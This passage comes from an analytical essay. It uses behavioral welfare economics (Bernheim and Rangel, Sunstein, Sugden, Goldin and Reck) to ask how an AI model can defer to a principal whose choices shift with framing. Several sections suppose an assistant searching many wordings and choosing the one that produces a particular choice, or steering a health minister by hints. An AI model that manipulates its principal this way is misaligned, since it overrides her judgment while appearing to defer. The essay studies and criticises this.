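The method also reaches a limit when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as they may be with severe dementia. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices then can't show what is good for her, and suggest using the choices of similar people whose thinking is not impaired. In the same way, an assistant that disqualified enough of the minister's answers would end up deferring to somebody else's choices.

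### Coherence and simplicity

Another approach is to find a large body of choices that fit together and ignore the few that don't. This uses only the choices as evidence, so it doesn't require brain scans or quizzes. But Bernheim and Rangel admit that all behavior is coherent within a narrow enough scope, because a single choice can't conflict with itself. They could not give a general test for when the scope is too narrow.

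The approach works in some settings. In the earlier example, a staged offer led someone to take payment plan B, although plan A paid more every year. If we treat decisions made all at once as coherent and decisions made in stages as anomalies, we exclude the staged offer, and A ranks above B again. Bernheim and Rangel prove that with an ordinary lifetime budget, this exclusion leaves only one optimum, the plan that the person would choose at the very start. But nobody has shown that her first self is wiser. Bernheim and Rangel explain that her first ranking decides the result because nobody can choose past consumption, so there is no evidence of how her later selves would rank whole plans.

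Coherence doesn't help with the disease problem, because the minister's answers about survivors may form one consistent pattern and her answers about deaths another. A search could also turn an anomaly into a pattern. After finding a paragraph that reversed one ranking, it could generate similar paragraphs for similar rankings until the reversals were as coherent as the original choices.

A simplicity rule would favor one-time choices between two options, on the theory that people understand these better. Researchers can test this factual claim. For example, people tend to favor items near the top of a list. If this tendency disappears with only two items, Bernheim would let the analyst rely on two-item choices without knowing what causes the tendency. However, pairwise choices can form a cycle, as in the earlier example of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and then they produce no usable ranking.

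The disease problem is already a one-time choice between two options, so this rule leaves it untouched. Extending the rule to wording would favor "200 people will be saved" over DeKay's complete descriptions, which are longer. Someone would have to decide whether brevity matters more than completeness. (Bernheim and Rangel also consider following what a person usually chooses, but that amounts to weighing frames by how common they are.)

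### Asking the person which of her choices count

Letting the minister decide which of her own answers should count seems more respectful, but her decision is also made under some frame, so it helps only if the analyst gives it authority over her other choices. Bernheim and Rangel regard that authority as arbitrary. The analyst could ask her whether her choices about wordings should overrule her choices about programs, but her answer would be a choice at a third level, and Bernheim and Rangel see "no logical stopping point". They add that her choices about choices may be circular, and that each level may conflict with the one above it.

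This could easily happen with the minister. She might say that the wording about deaths is more honest but that the one about survivors lets her think more clearly. The assistant could then ask her whether honesty or clear thinking should decide, but it can word that question in several ways too. A system that can search for ways to frame the original choice can also search for ways to frame each further question about how to choose between frames.

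In some conflicts, there is also no neutral time to decide which choice should count. If the person who chose a salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday is to decide this in advance, she has to do it on Monday or earlier, before the burger is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice made in advance can't objectively settle whether choices made in advance are the better guide.

Even a steady answer from the minister might not reveal what is better for her. Bernheim describes a man who shares a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else imposed an unequal split in his favor. Offering him the chance to hand over the decision wouldn't reveal this, because he would then be responsible for the unequal split and feel guilty anyway. Similarly, the minister might insist on the wording about deaths because asking for a gentler one would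 feel cowardly, whatever effect the wording has on her decision.

### What Bernheim counts as a mistake

Economists often call a choice a mistake if it goes against a person's true preferences, and then work out her true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. In 2016, Bernheim offered a definition that avoids this circle. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. It rests on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information the person has. He calls this *characterization failure*.
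2. Another available option is one she would choose instead in a setting where she understood the options correctly.

In his example, Norma has looked inside two boxes, a red one with apples and a yellow one with pears. She later picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her choice was a mistake if she would take the red box after a second look. If she prefers pears to apples anyway, she made the right choice for the wrong reason. Regret alone doesn't show that the choice was a mistake, because "I would have been happier with apples" may only mean that she has changed her mind. "I thought there were bananas" identifies the misunderstanding.

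Bernheim also describes a test with two assets. One is \$10 growing at 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days. The other pays \$24 after 15 days, the same amount to the nearest dollar. If someone will pay more for one than for the other, framing has affected the choice, but this doesn't show that either choice was a mistake. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, there are grounds for excluding choices about the first asset and keeping choices about the second.

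The definition depends on a distinction between *direct judgments*, about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, and *indirect judgments*, about things that lead to those outcomes. Norma's choice of box was an indirect judgment, and evidence can show that it was wrong. According to Bernheim, economic research has never shown a direct judgment to be wrong. An analyst who thinks Norma likes apples too much just has a different opinion about what makes a good life.

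### A true paragraph that changes her mind

Suppose the minister knows all the figures for both disease programs. The assistant adds a paragraph in which one of the 400 people who would die under the sure program says goodbye to his children. She already knew that the disease kills parents, so she learns nothing new from the paragraph, but it makes a true consequence vivid. She switches to the gamble, and when asked about the numbers immediately afterwards, she gets them all right.

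By Bernheim's definition, she has not made a mistake. He expects direct judgments themselves to vary with what is salient, because he thinks people weigh the parts of their experience afresh each time they choose. The paragraph and the plain description therefore both stay in the admissible set, so the rule ranks neither program above the other.

Bernheim took the same position on a study of sales tax by Chetty, Looney and Kroft. Shoppers bought less when the posted price included the tax than when the store added it at the register. The researchers treated purchases made when the posted price excluded tax as mistakes, although their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. In Bernheim's view, they had asserted the mistake without proving it. He suggested that a price including tax might make people think harder about what else they could do with the money, which would change their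 judgment without correcting any error.

The American pedestrian would also pass a quiz, since he knows which side the traffic comes from. But Bernheim still calls his choice a mistake, because he was not using that knowledge when he stepped into the road. So a factual test has to cover attention as well as knowledge. Someone could then argue that the vivid paragraph likewise kept the minister from using the knowledge that the gamble will probably kill everyone.

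Whether the risk had dropped out of her mind is a factual question, and asking her why she chose the gamble might answer it. But if she had the risk in mind and gave it less weight than before, we can't call this a failure of attention without a view about how much attention the risk deserved. Someone could also argue the reverse, that the plain description had kept her from grasping what 400 deaths meant.

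An assistant can therefore make two judgments about a frame. It can judge whether the minister understood what she was choosing, which is a factual question it can get right or wrong. It can also judge which of several true descriptions deserves her attention, but that question is evaluative, and if the assistant answers it for her, it is no longer deferring to her on that point.

Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) argues that the line between direct and indirect judgments is less clear. Norma may want apples because she wants a good snack, and a good snack because she wants a good afternoon. If a good life is the only thing she wants for its own sake, nearly every choice she makes is an indirect judgment and open to correction. A rule that protected only direct judgments would then hardly constrain an outsider. An assistant could declare that the minister ultimately wants to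 govern well, and treat her choice of program as a factual error about how to do so. Designers can prevent this by fixing in advance the level at which her judgment is final, but choosing that level is also an evaluative judgment.

### How far factual pruning goes

Factual pruning removes lies, the convoluted paragraph that makes the minister pick the wrong program by accident, and any presentation that hides the combined effect of two gambles. If the only frames that reverse a ranking work by confusing her, the ranking survives.

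A rule against misleading frames does not exclude an arbitrary number at the top of the page. Nothing about the number is false, and the minister may understand her options perfectly after seeing it. Almost everyone would agree that the number deserves no weight, but they would be judging its relevance rather than her understanding.

An assistant that searches only among accurate frames also has plenty of material. If twenty true consequences are worth mentioning, there are over a million different sets of them to dwell on, even if every version lists all twenty. How many rankings this breaks depends on how far emphasis can shift the weight she gives each one. Suppose the considerations in favor of one option add up to $P$ and those against it to $N$, and a frame can multiply or divide the weight of any consideration by up to $k$. The most damaging frame divides everything in favor by $k$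 and multiplies everything against by $k$, so the ranking survives every frame only if

$$\frac{P}{k} > kN, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{P}{N} > k^2$$

If emphasis can at most double or halve a weight, a ranking is safe when the considerations in its favor outweigh the others by more than four to one. That protects many firm preferences, but not the minister's choice between two programs with the same expected number of survivors. If emphasis has no limit, a ranking is safe only if no consideration counts against it, which is dominance again. So factual pruning alone may be enough if $k$ is small, but it can't prevent near-collapse if $k$ is large.

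No study in this section measures $k$ in people, but *Framing Matters* provides some evidence about language models. It rewrote scenarios, such as medical triage and legal cases, in ways meant to keep the facts the same. When the new version emphasized a value that favored the option a model had rejected, three small models changed their decisions in 36 to 47 percent of cases on average, compared with 18 to 22 percent for ordinary paraphrases. Vivid wording had no more effect than paraphrase, so for these models, at least, which considerations a description emphasized mattered much more than how vivid it was.

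### An admissibility rule on paper

To make these rewritings, the researchers needed written criteria for an acceptable frame, similar to those an assistant's designer would have to write. The criteria include keeping the scenario intact, preserving its facts, and not openly advocating an option. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, applied them by scoring each version from 1 to 5 on four scales.

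The pass marks contain value judgments. A version needed only a 3 for factual accuracy, which allows one or two added or missing minor details, and a 3 for neutrality, which allows one clear instance of explicit advocacy. The researchers did not penalize emphasis that favored one side, because they wanted to study it. That exemption is reasonable for an experiment, but the same rule would let the minister's assistant use every slanted selection of true facts.

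Three researchers with graduate-level training checked a sample of the scores. Their ratings differed from the model's by about a quarter of a point on average. Their rankings of the versions matched the model's least well on whether each version kept the facts, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.81 for how natural the writing sounded.

One of the examples with a perfect score changes a fact, which the rule was supposed to exclude. In the original scenario, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that might end civilization. The new version describes the sacrifice as "the one action that will prevent it". The original doesn't rule out alternatives, and someone who believes there are none faces a different choice.

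A superhuman search would make such gaps more serious. When several versions of a scenario passed, the procedure in *Framing Matters* favored those with the most noticeable framing. A search for reversals would similarly favor the passing versions that changed the most choices, and some of these would probably do so because of an error the judge had missed.

### Keeping the assistant's judgment in check

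Even if pruning always involves some evaluative judgment, a designer can try to limit its influence. Bernheim and Rangel would do this openly, by labeling a situation "provisionally suspect" where people generally agree that it makes information hard to process. Anyone who disagreed could restore it to the analysis and see whether the conclusions changed. They think evidence about how the person processed information could in principle settle any serious dispute. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that their framework withstands criticism from the economist Robert Sugden, who favors a more radical alternative.

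Being open about exclusions suits the unanimity rule well because one reversing frame is enough to defeat a ranking. The assistant could tell the minister that the sure program ranks first unless she counts any of three particular paragraphs, and show them to her so she can see how excluding them changed the ranking. But if she and the assistant agree that a vivid paragraph is accurate and that she understood it, more evidence about her understanding can't settle whether it should count. And if the search finds ten thousand such paragraphs, the assistant has to summarize them for her, and it has to choose a frame for the summary too.

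Sunstein is more willing to admit judgments about welfare. He proposes a working presumption that outsiders should treat people as the best judges of their own well-being, to the extent that those people are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioral biases. To apply it, he would ask what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when they take a broad view and their attention is not limited.

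The last test might exclude the paragraph about the dying father, since that paragraph narrows the minister's attention to one consequence. The test goes further than Bernheim's definition of a mistake, but someone still has to decide how broad a view is broad enough and what counts as a bias. Sunstein, in a later reply to Sugden, reports that Sugden has questioned when it makes sense to speak of bias and error at all.

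Sunstein also allows outsiders to override the presumption if a person's choices lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, such as one that is painful, brutal or short. He wants regulators to be very hesitant to do this, because reasonable people live well in many different ways. A limited power of this kind could still give an assistant something to act on if none of a person's preferences survived the search. If the search reversed even a preference for staying healthy over falling ill for no benefit, the assistant could rely on the judgment that health is better. The power would not help with close decisions, where reasonable people disagree. The presumption also covers only choices about one's own life, whereas the minister is choosing for 600 other people. And Sunstein is writing about regulators, whom voters and courts can hold to account, so an assistant that used the same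 power would need some comparable check.

The remaining possibility is for the minister, or someone she trusts, to set the rule before any search begins. She could require every description to give both survivors and deaths, in the same number of words, and forbid stories about individuals. If she did this before knowing which programs would be on offer, neither she nor the assistant could choose the rule to get a particular answer. She could also fix a short list of wordings and tell the assistant to ignore all others. If the list had twelve wordings, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reversing a ranking, as assumed earlier, about 89 percent of rankings would stay the same under all twelve.

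A short list prevents collapse because it excludes most of the frames the search could find. She chose those twelve wordings using her own value judgments, but her choice also depended on how she thought about framing at the time, and an assistant that helped her draft the list could have influenced that thinking. A more general rule would need interpretation whenever a new kind of frame appeared, and if the assistant interpreted it, the result would again depend on the assistant's judgment. She could ask an independent reviewer to interpret the rule instead, but the reviewer would then decide which true descriptions deserve attention. She might also come to think her old rule was foolish, and the assistant would have to decide whether the rule or her new opinion of it had authority.

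## Whether a reasoner free of error would still be moved by frames

Any rule for excluding frames needs someone to interpret it when a new kind of frame turns up. A designer might hope to avoid such rules by asking what the health minister would choose if she made no errors. If she would then give the same answer under every wording, the assistant could defer to that answer, and a search for wordings that reverse her actual choices would only find new ways to confuse her.

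Economists who look for a person's "true" preferences behind her inconsistent choices have a similar hope. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that these economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given a good reason to believe that this agent exists.

### Joe and SuperReasoner

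Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein described a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. They wanted the director to arrange the counter so that customers would be better off by their own judgment. They counted a decision as bad if the customer would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Infante and colleagues take that list literally. Joe is an ordinary customer who picks the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when that is at the front. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control, and all the information in every publication and database. His feelings are still Joe's. The argument that he might also choose differently when the food moves goes roughly like this:

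1. SuperReasoner feels the same pull toward the more prominent food as Joe does.
2. He knows everything relevant about both foods, including how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it.
3. This knowledge may not determine which food is better for him overall.
4. If sound reasoning doesn't determine which is better, he violates no principle of reasoning by following the pull.
5. So he can choose cake under one arrangement and fruit under the other without making any error.

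Infante and colleagues can grant that SuperReasoner knows the cake's position is irrelevant, which one might raise as an objection to step 4. He has no view about which food is better, and he has to eat something, so the cake's position can affect his choice without leading him to judge the cake better.

Step 4 is less convincing if following the pull costs money. Infante and colleagues say that Joe would pay a small premium for the more prominent food. Suppose he pays 10 cents extra for cake on Monday and, after the director has switched the two foods, 10 cents extra for fruit on Tuesday. He could have saved 20 cents by eating fruit on Monday and cake on Tuesday. A perfect reasoner who foresaw the switch and didn't care which food he ate on which day would not pay the extra. SuperReasoner may therefore be moved by frames only when he can't foresee losing money by it.

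The argument depends most on step 3. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that some algorithm must turn all the facts about cake and fruit into one correct answer, but they don't prove that none exists. They also accept that some choices are mistakes. When several energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks an expensive one has presumably made an error, because we can assume she would rather pay less. The argument shows that perfect reasoning is compatible with being moved by frames, but not how many of a person's choices are like Joe's.

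If a truly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. We might have no way to discover that ranking, and it would be odd to call it Joe's hidden preference.

### How Savage corrected himself

The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for rational choice under uncertainty in 1954, tried to reason his way out of an inconsistency. He considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, one between gambles 1 and 2 and the other between gambles 3 and 4. The table shows what each gamble pays, depending on which of 100 numbered tickets a lottery draws.

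| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$500,000 | \$0 | \$500,000 | \$0 |
| 2 to 11 | \$500,000 | \$2,500,000 | \$500,000 | \$2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 | \$0 | \$0 |

Savage first saw the gambles as bare probabilities, without the tickets, and preferred 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. His own axioms forbid this. If $u$ is the utility of a prize and $u(0) = 0$, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

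$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000)$$

and preferring 4 to 3 requires the opposite.

He then rearranged the gambles by ticket, as in the table. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he ignored them. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a certain \$500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning \$2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

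Infante and colleagues point out that Savage had asked himself a third question and trusted his answer to it more than his answers to the other two. He was entitled to do that, but nothing shows that his resolution was the only correct one. If he had trusted his preference for gamble 4 most, the same axioms would have required him to give up his preference for gamble 1 instead. An assistant that helped the minister make her answers consistent could likewise influence the result by choosing which reformulation to show her.

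### Hausman's and Bernheim's replies

Infante and colleagues also criticize the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who replied that an analyst can identify error-free preferences without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that Joe really prefers fruit.

In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues add detail to the example. Joe cares about his health, but he also cares about small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If we ask him which of these moments represents his true self, his answer may depend on where he is at the time.

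Hausman's evidence could still be good in particular cases. If Joe regretted cake wherever we asked him and never regretted fruit, the story about the mirror would not apply to him. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no *general* reason to expect a preference that holds in every context. A defender could also give up the idea of an inner agent and define Joe's corrected preferences as those of the most similar person whose attitudes are fully consistent. But someone who always chose cake and someone who always chose fruit might be equally similar to Joe.

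Sugden later developed the criticism in a book, *The Community of Advantage*, and Bernheim (2021) replied with *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*. Bernheim's theory is harder to criticize than most because $P^*$ does not assume a single preference behind all the choices. Thoma (2020) also defends it against Sugden, but thinks the defense works only if economists rethink the theory's normative foundations.

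The SuperReasoner example therefore doesn't refute the unanimity rule, but it does undermine one way of protecting the rule from collapse. If an error-free minister could still switch between the disease programs, removing every frame that causes an error would not restore her ranking of them.

### Whether full information would settle it

Philosophers had already debated a similar idea in *full-information accounts*, on which, roughly, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and made no errors. As Loeb (1995) explains, Richard Brandt counted desires as rational if they would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic", a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. On Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed.

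Such accounts are appealing in cases where someone is about to drink from a glass without knowing it contains poison. She wants the drink, but learning that one fact would change her mind, and most people would say her informed desire is the better guide.

A harder case is Brandt's own example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the job after cognitive psychotherapy. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which can affect desire differently. Suppose the new job involves an hour's drive each way. The professor could read that figure, watch a film of the traffic, or work out how many days a year he would spend in the car. All three are accurate, but he might want the job after one and not after another.

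Brandt required the representation to be vivid, but both the film and the calculation could be vivid. If we pick whichever one produces the desire that seems sensible to us, our judgment determines what is good for the professor. A search over framings can therefore continue after the person knows all the facts, by looking for a way of representing them that reverses her preference.

She might avoid this if she could take in every representation, and every life she might lead, from a single standpoint. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" that would include the perspectives we would have in each of our possible lives, but doubts that one person could occupy it. To appreciate a life of solitary prayer from the inside, someone may need traits that would stop her from appreciating a life in politics.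 An adviser with neither set of traits would miss something about both lives, and one with only the first set might favor prayer.

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, as Norlin (1995) notes in a review. A fully informed self might be so different that the actual person has no reason to take its advice. For example, she may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with her current motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that these ideals are among her motives, so a full-information account can include them.

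The best defense of these accounts may be to give up on a complete ranking. One option could count as better for the minister if she would prefer it under *every* accurate and complete representation of the facts. She wouldn't need to know what every possible life is like to compare two disease programs. Velleman's objection would then rule out only the rankings that depend on the representation. Others would remain, such as her preference for not drinking poison.

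This is the unanimity rule again, applied to a better-informed person. How much the rule ranks depends on how far emphasis can still move her, which is the unknown $k$ from the previous section. Her $k$ is probably smaller than the actual minister's, because a vivid paragraph should have less effect on someone who has already thought about its subject from many angles. But it could still be large enough for the search to find framings that move her.

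### When the choice of words is evidence

As the "Community Game" experiment suggested, a wording can change what people believe without stating any facts. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006) that a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings can carry information. For example, people tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that the glass was probably full before.

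The minister might infer from "200 people will be saved" that advisers had expected fewer to be saved, and from "400 people will die" that they had expected fewer to die. Her switch would then be a sensible response to different beliefs rather than a reversal of her preferences.

That inference depends on how the speaker chose the words. Suppose human advisers talk about lives saved 80 percent of the time when a program is better than they expected, and 30 percent of the time when it is worse. If the minister starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, hearing about lives saved should raise her confidence that the program is better than expected to

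$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.3} \approx 73\%$$

Now suppose a search chose the wording only for its effect on her, and would have chosen it just as often whether the program was better or worse than expected. The wording is then no evidence about the program, and her confidence should stay at 50 percent. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the wording came from such a search, and the search produces wording about lives saved half the time in either case, her confidence should rise only to about 52 percent.

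She may still learn something about the assistant from its wording. If it steers her toward whichever program it considers better, she can treat the wording as a hidden recommendation. That could be useful if she trusts its judgment, but the assistant could simply have told her what it thought. An assistant that makes her choice for her by hinting is not deferring to her.

Information leakage also gives the designer a factual reason to exclude some frames. Suppose the assistant tests wordings by predicting how the minister would choose, and the predicted minister assumes that a human adviser wrote them in the ordinary way. Some of the reversals the assistant finds will depend on that false assumption. On Bernheim's definition, a choice that rests on such a misunderstanding can be a mistake, so the designer can exclude that choice without deciding which program is better.

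The assistant could find these cases by predicting what she would choose if she knew where the wording came from. If she no longer switches, the original effect probably came from her inference about the speaker. If she still switches, she may be drawing the inference out of habit, or the wording may be affecting her in some other way. For instance, a number she knows a machine picked at random carries no information about the programs, but it might still affect her choice.

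### One option with two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives a different defense of responding to frames in *Frame It Again* (2020). On his view, a person can rationally prefer an option under one description and reject it under another, while knowing that both describe the same option. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers *following the goddess's will* to *failing his ships and people*, but prefers *failing his ships and people* to *murdering his daughter*. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

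The minister could likewise see the sure program as rescuing 200 people and as abandoning 400. Both descriptions are true, and each gives her a reason that the other makes easy to overlook. She can switch between them without having misunderstood or learned anything. She has good reasons on both sides, and the unanimity rule correctly ranks neither program above the other.

A reasoner who has both descriptions in mind can sometimes weigh the reasons together and reach a verdict, and Bermúdez himself recommends looking at a hard decision through several frames. But the weighing may also depend on the frame. Someone thinking about loyalty to his army may give murder less weight than someone thinking as a father, and there may be no neutral description under which to compare their reasons.

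Bermúdez's defense covers fewer frames than a search would find. A random number at the top of the page gives the minister no reason to prefer either program, so Bermúdez offers no grounds for respecting its effect on her. If the search produced ten thousand vivid paragraphs about the people who would die, most of them would probably draw on the same few reasons, so the resulting reversals would be much weaker evidence of a deep conflict than their number suggests.

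### Nothing to find

When the unanimity rule ranks neither of two options above the other, the person may have a preference that the rule missed because some frame obscured it, or she may have no preference between them.

In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of \$7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at a median of \$3.12. A single student might give both answers, depending on the question. If the mug is really worth \$5 to her, the range from \$3.12 to \$7.12 is an imprecise measurement, and better evidence might narrow it. If she has no single value for the mug, the range already describes her valuation completely, and a single figure such as \$5 would be made up.

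$P^*$ can't distinguish these cases because her choices are the same in both. The assistant might get further evidence by letting her think at length on two separate occasions, starting from a different question each time. If she settled near \$5 both times, that would suggest she had a value to find, or at least that she could form one that didn't depend on the starting point. If she settled near \$3 once and near \$7 the other time, it would be hard to see why either answer was the true one. The assistant would have to avoid guiding her toward one answer, since it could easily make her two answers agree.

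If the minister has no underlying preferences to find, collapse counts less against the rule. The search has shown that she lacks preferences the assistant had attributed to her, not that the rule missed real ones. Armstrong suspected that people often lack such preferences. But the assistant still has to act, and whatever ranking it uses to fill the gap will come from somewhere other than her existing preferences.

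Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor would estimate how far the patient's choices depart from expected utility theory, the theory behind Savage's axioms, and then remove the departures. Infante and colleagues deny that this recovers what the patient really wanted. Someone who has just read that a risk is 1 percent, for example, can give it extra weight without believing that it is higher.

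They would accept the same calculation as *regularization*, which means adjusting untidy data to fit a model the analyst wants to use. An economist does something similar when a model of unemployment gives every worker one home but some workers have two. The economist has to pick one but doesn't claim to know where the worker truly lives. An assistant could likewise fill a gap in the minister's preferences, provided it told her that it had partly constructed the ranking itself.

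### Protecting opportunities instead

Sugden prefers to leave the gap unfilled. His *opportunity criterion* respects people's choices without referring to any preferences behind them. In its simplest form, a person's new set of options $O'$ is at least as good as her old set $O$ whenever it contains everything she could choose before ($O \subseteq O'$), and better if it also adds something. Replying to critics of *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden holds that his approach puts opportunity before welfare and looks for arrangements that people could agree to for their mutual benefit.

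Even if a superhuman search reversed every preference the minister has, this ranking would not change, because a menu with both disease programs would still contain more options than a menu with one. An assistant that followed the criterion would keep both programs available and carry out whichever she chose.

The criterion has gaps too. It doesn't rank two menus when each contains something the other lacks, and it doesn't determine a choice when the minister is unreachable and the assistant has to pick a program itself. It also counts extra options as a benefit, even ones a person might rather not have. The payment plan with a tempting swap attached gave her more options than the same plan without it, but she avoided it because she foresaw that she would give in. The minister's choice also affects more than her own opportunities, since it determines which of 600 other people survive.

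The most serious gap concerns steering. If the assistant talks about deaths and the minister picks the gamble, her opportunities are intact because she could still have picked the sure program. Infante and colleagues suggest that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want public officials to respect those choices. That is plausible when the context is a shop display or a chance remark, but less so when the official has tested a million contexts and picked the one that would produce a particular choice.

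An assistant could extend the idea of opportunity by letting the minister see the rejected wordings, ask for others, take more time, and reverse her decision where possible. She would then be more likely to notice that she was being steered. But she could read only a few of the million wordings, and the assistant would still have to choose which to show her first.

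## Proposals that weigh frames instead of requiring unanimity

Under the unanimity rule, a single frame that reverses a ranking rules it out, even if a million other frames support it. A designer who finds this too strict could draw conclusions about what a person wants even when frames disagree. Economists have tried this by treating people whose choices don't depend on the frame as a guide to everyone else, and by giving each frame a weight.

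### Learning from people who don't switch

A *consistent chooser* makes the same choice under every frame considered. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn what consistent choosers want even when researchers see each person choose only once.

Suppose a firm wants to know how many of its employees want to join its pension plan. When employees have to sign up (opt-in), 40 percent enroll. When the firm enrolls everyone who doesn't refuse (opt-out), 80 percent end up enrolled. Each employee faces only one of the two defaults, chosen at random.

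The method depends on *frame monotonicity*, the assumption that a frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Here it means that making enrollment the default may lead some people to enroll but never leads anyone to refuse. Anyone who signs up under opt-in would then also have stayed in under opt-out, so the 40 percent who sign up are consistent choosers. So are the 20 percent who refuse under opt-out. Together they make up 60 percent of employees, and the share of them who enroll is

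$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.20} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The remaining 40 percent go along with whatever the default is.

To infer preferences from choices, Goldin and Reck also assume that consistent choosers want what they choose. This assumption fails if some other bias affects people under both defaults. For example, someone who always puts today's spending first might refuse the pension under either default and regret it later.

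The result differs from what the firm would get by flipping a coin between the two defaults. Goldin and Reck point out that mixing two wordings at random pulls the total toward 50 percent. If the pension figures were votes on a referendum that needed 65 percent to pass, the referendum would fail with 60 percent under a random mix of wordings, even though two thirds of the consistent voters favored it.

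They applied the method to 9,887 employees of a large health care and insurance firm that switched from opt-in to opt-out in April 1998. Enrollment was 49.1 percent before the switch and 85.9 percent after it. So 63.2 percent of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enroll. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about everyone else:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
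|---|---|
| None | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They follow it because the choice matters too little to them to be worth the effort | 69.2% |

The assumption in the second row is probably false. Employees earning over \$50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under \$20,000, and the consistent employees in the higher income group were also about 40 points more likely to prefer enrolling than those in the lower one. Still, the consistent choosers seem to have had sensible reasons, since the groups least interested in enrolling were also the most likely to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions.

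The method estimates how many people in a group want something, so it is less useful to an assistant with one principal. If the health minister's choice between the two disease programs changes with the framing, the assistant could do what most consistent choosers like her want, but it would have to assume that she would agree with them if framing didn't affect her.

Monotonicity can help more directly if the minister resists a frame. Suppose the assistant describes the outcomes in terms of survivors, which pushes people toward the sure program, but the minister picks the gamble anyway. If monotonicity holds, she would also pick it after hearing about deaths, so one question is enough to show that her choice is the same under both wordings.

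### What stronger frames do to the estimate

Suppose a search finds much stronger ways to present the pension plan, so that 10 percent enroll under one presentation and 95 percent under the other. Then only 15 percent of employees choose consistently, though two thirds of them still prefer to enroll. If the search pushes the figures to 0 and 100 percent, nobody chooses consistently, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the method gives no answer.

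Before that point, the main problem is that 15 percent of employees now have to represent the other 85 percent, and people who can resist such strong frames may also have unusual preferences. Sampling error is a smaller problem because, with 1,000 employees under each presentation, the standard error of the two-thirds figure rises only from 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

Small failures of monotonicity also matter more. Suppose 5 percent of employees are contrarians who reject whatever a presentation pushes them toward. The calculation wrongly counts them as consistent choosers. With the original enrollment rates of 40 and 80 percent, removing them raises the share who prefer to enroll from 67 to 70 percent. With rates of 10 and 95 percent, removing them raises it from 67 to 100 percent, because everyone who refused under the second presentation was a contrarian.

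A default clearly favors one option, so it is plausible that few people react against it. But a vivid paragraph can easily move one reader toward an option and another away from it, so monotonicity is much harder to defend for the frames a search would produce.

Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) extends the method to many frames. If the frames differ only in how strongly they push, the analysis needs only the two most extreme ones, and a person's choice reveals her preference only if she would make it under every frame. This in effect applies the unanimity rule to each person separately, so each stronger frame the search finds can shrink the group whose preferences the method can identify.

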